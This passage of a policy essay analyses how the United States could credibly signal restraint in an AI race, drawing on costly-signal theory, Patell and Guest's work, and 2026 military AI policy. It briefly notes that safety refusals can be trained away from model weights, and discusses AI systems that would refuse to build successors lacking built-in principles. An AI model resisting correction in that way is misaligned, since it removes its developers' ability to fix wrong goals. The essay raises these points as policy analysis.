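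20c + 2(1 − c) = 2 + 18c per cent

This is lower than 10% only if c, the probability of a close race, is below about 0.44. If c is higher, both sides would on average be safer not knowing.

Published loss figures have begun to show how close some developers are to each other. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own evaluation data and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could make this comparison because it had access to the data and splits text into tokens in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic use different data and units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of their curves but cannot tell who is ahead. A shared test would give inspectors a better measure, but the two companies would also learn from it how close their race is. In this model, that knowledge could make the race more dangerous unless the test came with an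 enforceable limit.

People also disagree about how large a gap between the United States and China would be safe. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. Nathan Lambert estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months, which gives a rough idea of the size of the lead, since many of the strongest open models are Chinese. A six-week delay would use up between 15% and 23% of such a lead.

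For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Evaluations over the previous year had consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people still described China as catching up. Qian attributes this to anxiety about losing, which leads people to notice evidence that seems to confirm their fear. American policy implies that a larger lead is always better, and as long as that is the aim, no measured gap will be large enough to justify a pause.

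## How a state could prove that it will hold back

If the United States keeps trying to widen its lead in AI, its rivals have to guess what it would do with an overwhelming lead. A government that expects to lose its independence may decide to attack while it still can. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest consider how the United States could persuade such a government that its survival is not at risk.

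Patell and Guest discuss a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get one's way across every form of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They call using it to threaten another country's survival "trampling", and restraint means choosing not to trample anyone despite being able to. They don't claim that restraint is the best policy. Hendrycks and Khoja, who favour deterrence through the threat of sabotage, hold that states cannot trust each other with superintelligence. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility of building such trust deliberately.

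### Four kinds of costly signal

The model has two states. The first is about to gain a decisive advantage, and its rival cannot observe whether it is restrained or aggressive. The first state can send a signal at a cost of m. The rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, which would cost each side c. If there is no war, the first state gets its advantage and decides whether to use it against the rival. Using it gains an aggressive state a prize D and a restrained state nothing, and the rival loses L, which is greater than c.

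The political scientist Kai Quek sorted costly signals into four kinds, according to when the state incurs the cost and whether its later behaviour changes that cost.

| Signal | When the state pays | Military AI example | Can it make an aggressive state hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public vow never to use AI for a first strike | Yes, if the penalty m is at least as large as the prize D |
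| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Building ranges to test AI weapons | No |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Keeping continuous accounts of the AI chips in military data centres | No |
| Reducible costs | At once, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Depositing AI chips abroad and forfeiting them after a first strike | Yes, on the same condition as tying hands |

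In this model, tying hands works without revealing which states are sincere. Restrained and aggressive states both make the promise, and both keep it because the penalty for breaking it is larger than the prize. The promise would distinguish them only if aggressive states refused to make it and accepted a preventive war instead. An aggressive state would do that only if the penalty exceeded the prize by at least as much as it would lose from the war, and if leaving its advantage unused would hurt it at least as much as the war. Leaving it unused might hurt that much if the rival would soon build powerful AI of its own.

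Sunk costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive state has more reason to avoid a preventive war than a restrained one. Suppose either state would lose 20 in the war, and an aggressive state that avoided it could go on to take a prize worth 50. A restrained state would spend up to 20 to prevent the war, while an aggressive one would spend up to 70 because it would also get the prize. Any signal too expensive for the aggressive state would therefore be too expensive for the restrained one as well.

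This result depends on the assumption that war costs both kinds of state the same. If a restrained government dreaded war so much that it would accept a cost of 80 to avoid one, a rival could use a signal costing 75 to tell the two kinds apart. But the rival would already have to know how much the government dreaded war, which is most of what the rival is trying to find out.

The cost of a weapons demonstration is mostly sunk, so on this reasoning the demonstration is not evidence that the owner will hold back. Installment costs have the same weakness, because an aggressive state would also keep paying them until it no longer needed to pretend to be restrained.

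A reducible cost works like a deposit, which is paid up front and can be recovered later. CSET gives the example of investing in more interpretable AI models, whose workings people can follow. These cost more at first but may save money over time. They would be a poor signal of restraint, however, because an aggressive state would enjoy the same savings. For a reducible cost to signal restraint, the state must be able to recover it only by keeping its promise to hold back.

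### When the prize outgrows the penalty

A penalty that keeps a state from betrayal today may be too small once that state is much stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Suppose an American government that broke a public promise now would lose allies, trade and votes worth 30 in total.

| Situation | Prize from trampling the rival | Penalty for breaking the promise | Net gain from betrayal |
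|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| A larger lead in AI | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| A decisive advantage | 200 | 10 | 190 |

Even an aggressive government would keep a promise to hold back today, but it would break that promise once it had a decisive advantage, partly because the prize would be ten times larger and partly because other countries could no longer do much to punish it. A rival that expects this may attack while the promise still holds. Fearon and Powell used the same commitment problem to explain preventive war.

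Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy if the country gains from it. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because a country could prosper through AI without becoming a hated tyrant, but they doubt it would be enough by itself.

Deposits have the same problem. A sum that looks enormous now could be trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing something that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

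### When the government changes

The second difficulty, the type shift problem, is that a restrained government may not stay restrained. Officials leave office, and those who stay may change their aims. Nobody has held a decisive advantage of this kind before, so a rival has no precedent to judge by and may assume the worst.

Let p be the chance that a restrained government has turned aggressive by the time it gains its advantage. If an aggressive government would trample its rival, waiting costs the rival pL on average, whereas a preventive war costs c. The rival therefore waits only if

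p ≤ c / L

Suppose that war now would do the rival 20 units of harm, and being trampled later would do it 100. The rival would then attack if it thought the chance of being trampled was above 20%. Suppose also that the government has a 5% chance of turning aggressive each year and would not turn back. The chance that it has turned aggressive is 18.5% after four years and 22.6% after five, so the rival would wait if it expected the government's advantage to arrive in four years, but would attack now if it expected the advantage in five.

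Patell and Guest argue that a change of government can make a tying-hands promise fail, but their payoffs support a narrower conclusion. If the penalty exceeds the prize, a government that turns aggressive still does better by keeping the promise. A change of government is dangerous when the new leaders value the prize so highly, or care so little about the penalty, that they would gain by breaking the promise.

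American policy on AI has already changed in this way. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on AI and national security and its associated guidance. A rival that had been reassured by the earlier memorandum would have learned that a new administration can withdraw such reassurance.

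Real rivals are less certain about the future than the one in the model, which makes restraint easier to demonstrate. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible at all and, if it is, a 50% chance that the United States would get it. If the model's other numbers stay the same, the rival waits as long as it puts the chance of an aggressive American government below 80%, instead of 20%. The promise may also need to last only until the rival catches up, so Patell and Guest think that several imperfect measures together might keep a rival from attacking.

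### Removing the option

A state could also try to make betrayal impossible instead of harmful to itself. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to dominate a rival, such as the ability to design radically new weapons. Or it might build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them, even when their operators ask.

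A rival that believed in such a guarantee would not have to worry about American intentions. But developers cannot yet train AI systems to refuse reliably, and users keep finding ways around the refusals. AI systems also tend to gain dangerous abilities along with general ones. An AI barred from designing weapons could still make discoveries in physics or biology that people then turn into weapons, and a ban broad enough to prevent this would also rule out much useful research.

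The rival would also have to check that the AI systems it can see are safe and that there are no others. Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train away its refusals, so inspecting the original model would prove little about the copy that the military runs. Ruling out hidden systems would mean tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the country.

The guarantee would also have to hold in later AI systems, because AI systems help to build their successors. In principle, each system could refuse to help build any successor that lacked the guarantee. Patell and Guest see a serious danger in this, since developers rely on being able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong. A method for making an AI's principles permanent could also make bad principles permanent.

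### What a rival could check

Patell and Guest also propose measures that the United States could start on now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States already promised in the UN Charter, into a model specification, the document that sets out how an AI system should behave. The government could also require a public process for any change to the specification, and track who has access to versions of the model without the limits.

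Congress could take more control over decisions to use force. At present a president can order limited military action and continue it for 60 days without a vote, but must report it to Congress within 48 hours. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that the air strikes on Libya did not count as "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply. A new law would need careful wording, because a first strike by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. One bill from 2014 would not have covered such a strike, since it applied to combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week.

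These measures differ greatly in how much a foreign government could verify.

| Measure | What a rival could check | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty rules in a model specification | The published text, and the behaviour of any model it can use | Whether the military runs a different version |
| Limits built into AI chips | The chips that inspectors may examine | Whether there are other chips elsewhere |
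| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | Their public statements and careers | How they would behave with far more power |
| War-powers legislation | The text, and whether Congress votes before an open attack | Covert operations, which a president may disclose to only a few members |
| AI chips deposited abroad | The number of chips, if the host country reports it | Whether the chips at home are enough for an attack |
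| Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack | The design of any weapon it may take apart | Later changes to the software, and unrestricted weapons elsewhere |

Legislation is the easiest to check, but it restrains a government only if the government obeys it. The hardware limits could be a stronger restraint, but the technology may take several years to develop.

Patell and Guest call the deposit of chips speculative. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. The United States would keep using the chips remotely, so it could leave them abroad indefinitely, whereas with a deposit of money it could wait until the money came back and then attack. An aggressive United States might try to take the chips back by force, but would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

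Weapons that fire only after an attack, which the engineer Eric Drexler called active shields, need a way to detect that an attack has happened. The owner would want to be able to fool the detection system in order to strike first, and the enemy would want to fool it into keeping the weapons locked. Limiting where a weapon works, for example by making a missile stop working outside a certain area, is easier because the weapon only has to measure its own position.

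Under another scheme, a state that struck first would automatically lose important assets, such as the power supply to its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a roughly similar rule, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A military version could be disastrous if a false alarm triggered it.

Some of these ideas conflict with current American policy. NSPM-11 requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. The United States could still install locks that it controlled itself, but those would reassure a rival much less. One of the memorandum's goals is "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", which is close to what Patell and Guest think rivals fear.

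### Pledges on human control

Governments have so far made much more modest promises. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China's official summary of the meeting repeated the point.

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, welcomes this statement but stresses that it is not binding. Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep human control over decisions about nuclear weapons, without mentioning AI. A draft of the American-led declaration on responsible military AI included similar language, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

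Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

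VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that the agreement is not in any written statement from the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has said which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance. A public promise constrains a government only if others can tell when it is broken, which they could not do without those details.

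The 2024 statement is clearer, but it required little of either side. In 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal launch decisions. The American pledge on anti-satellite tests also required little, but other countries can detect a breach by tracking the debris. Radar cannot show whether a person or a program decided to fire a missile. Shanahan also warns that AI may shape a nuclear decision indirectly, through the intelligence that reaches the leader who makes it.

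More importantly, human control does not guarantee restraint, because a president who fully controls every weapon can still order a first strike. These pledges can ease the fear that a machine will start a war by mistake, which automation raised in Schwartz and Horowitz's first survey. They do almost nothing to reassure a government that fears a deliberate attack.

Regular talks may be more useful than the wording of a promise. Patell and Guest think continuing diplomacy helps with the type shift problem because it gives a rival fresh evidence about a government's aims and lets that government learn whether its promises are working. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Trump said afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

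### American policy on autonomous weapons in 2026

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It is meant to ensure that the people in charge of these weapons apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon website. It does not require a person to approve each attack. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

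NSPM-11 ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, or by early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. Patell and Guest had listed a change to this directive as one way to show restraint. They warned that rivals might instead take any revision as a sign that the United States knew of new AI capabilities. The administration's stated purpose, faster adoption, makes that reading more likely.

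In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine and now expects "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a person is always involved in critical decisions. Both can be true, since the doctrine describes the future and the reply describes current practice, but a rival planning for the 2030s will care more about the doctrine.

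At UN talks in Geneva in September, the American and Russian delegations removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before an attack. Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian report that draws on The Washington Post, says they also struck out demands that such systems act predictably and reliably. Later that month Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare.

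Even American auditors, who have much more access than a foreign government would, find it hard to tell how closely the Pentagon follows its own guidelines. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these answers.

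A law would be harder to reverse than a directive, because a president cannot repeal it alone. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports a committee vote in favor of such rules, though they are still far from becoming law. Any law would also have to define which systems it covers. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that picks targets should count as a weapon system too, since a rule that covers only drones and missiles would miss it.

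### When companies and governments send different signals

CSET's report *Decoding Intentions* applied the four kinds of signal to three cases: military AI, the American promotion of "democratic AI", and companies' release of large language models. According to CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, governments have to decide whether to reveal a capability and through which channels. The choice of channel matters for restraint too, because a test may suggest different intentions if a general announces it than if a diplomat does.

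Democratic AI means building respect for human rights and privacy into the technology. CSET considers American statements about it costly signals, because they may alienate partners that do not share these values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. But a costly signal can still give little evidence of restraint, and the Chinese government could easily take this one as criticism of its political system.

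CSET's case study of companies includes Anthropic's decision to delay releasing Claude until another company had a similarly capable product. CSET treats the lost business as an installment cost that showed Anthropic was willing to avoid a rush. By Patell and Guest's reasoning, such a cost reveals something about a company's aims at the time but does not bind it later. By 2026 Anthropic was releasing new frontier models every few months.

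CSET also found that a signal can be powerful when governments and companies both send it. American policy now discourages companies from adding promises of their own. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reads NSPM-11 as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The government's concern is reasonable, since a supplier that can switch off a weapon in wartime endangers the troops who rely on it. But the policy removes one of the few outside checks on military AI that a rival could have observed.

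### Does reassurance weaken deterrence?

A rival that feels safe may become bolder. In Payne's simulated crises, opponents took advantage of GPT-5.2's reputation for holding back. In work on nuclear programmes, Volpe also found a tension between making a threat believable and promising not to carry it out.

Patell and Guest answer the related objection that the United States should not make concessions to its adversaries. They reply that restraint is meant to benefit the United States, because a preventive war against a country of similar strength would do it terrible harm even if it won. The United States would give up only the ability to threaten that country's survival. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

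This reply explains why restraint may be worth its drawbacks, but a pledge could still make American threats less believable. Deterrence can improve even so, as the worked example at the start shows. In that example, the rival held back only if its confidence in the defender's display was above 0.8 + 2r, where r was the risk it saw of being harmed even if it did not attack. If r is 5%, the rival needs to be more than 90% confident to hold back, so it attacks if its confidence is 88%. A pledge that cut r to 1% would lower the threshold to 82%, and the rival would then hold back even if the pledge also reduced its confidence to 85%.

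American promises to defend allies make the trade harder. If the United States pledged never to strike first, it would have to say whether it could still use its AI weapons after an attack on an ally. Ruling that out would give allies reason to doubt American protection, but a rival might see an exception as a loophole. The United States partly justified its 2025 strikes on Iran as defense of another country, and Patell and Guest note that a government could justify overpowering a rival in the same way.
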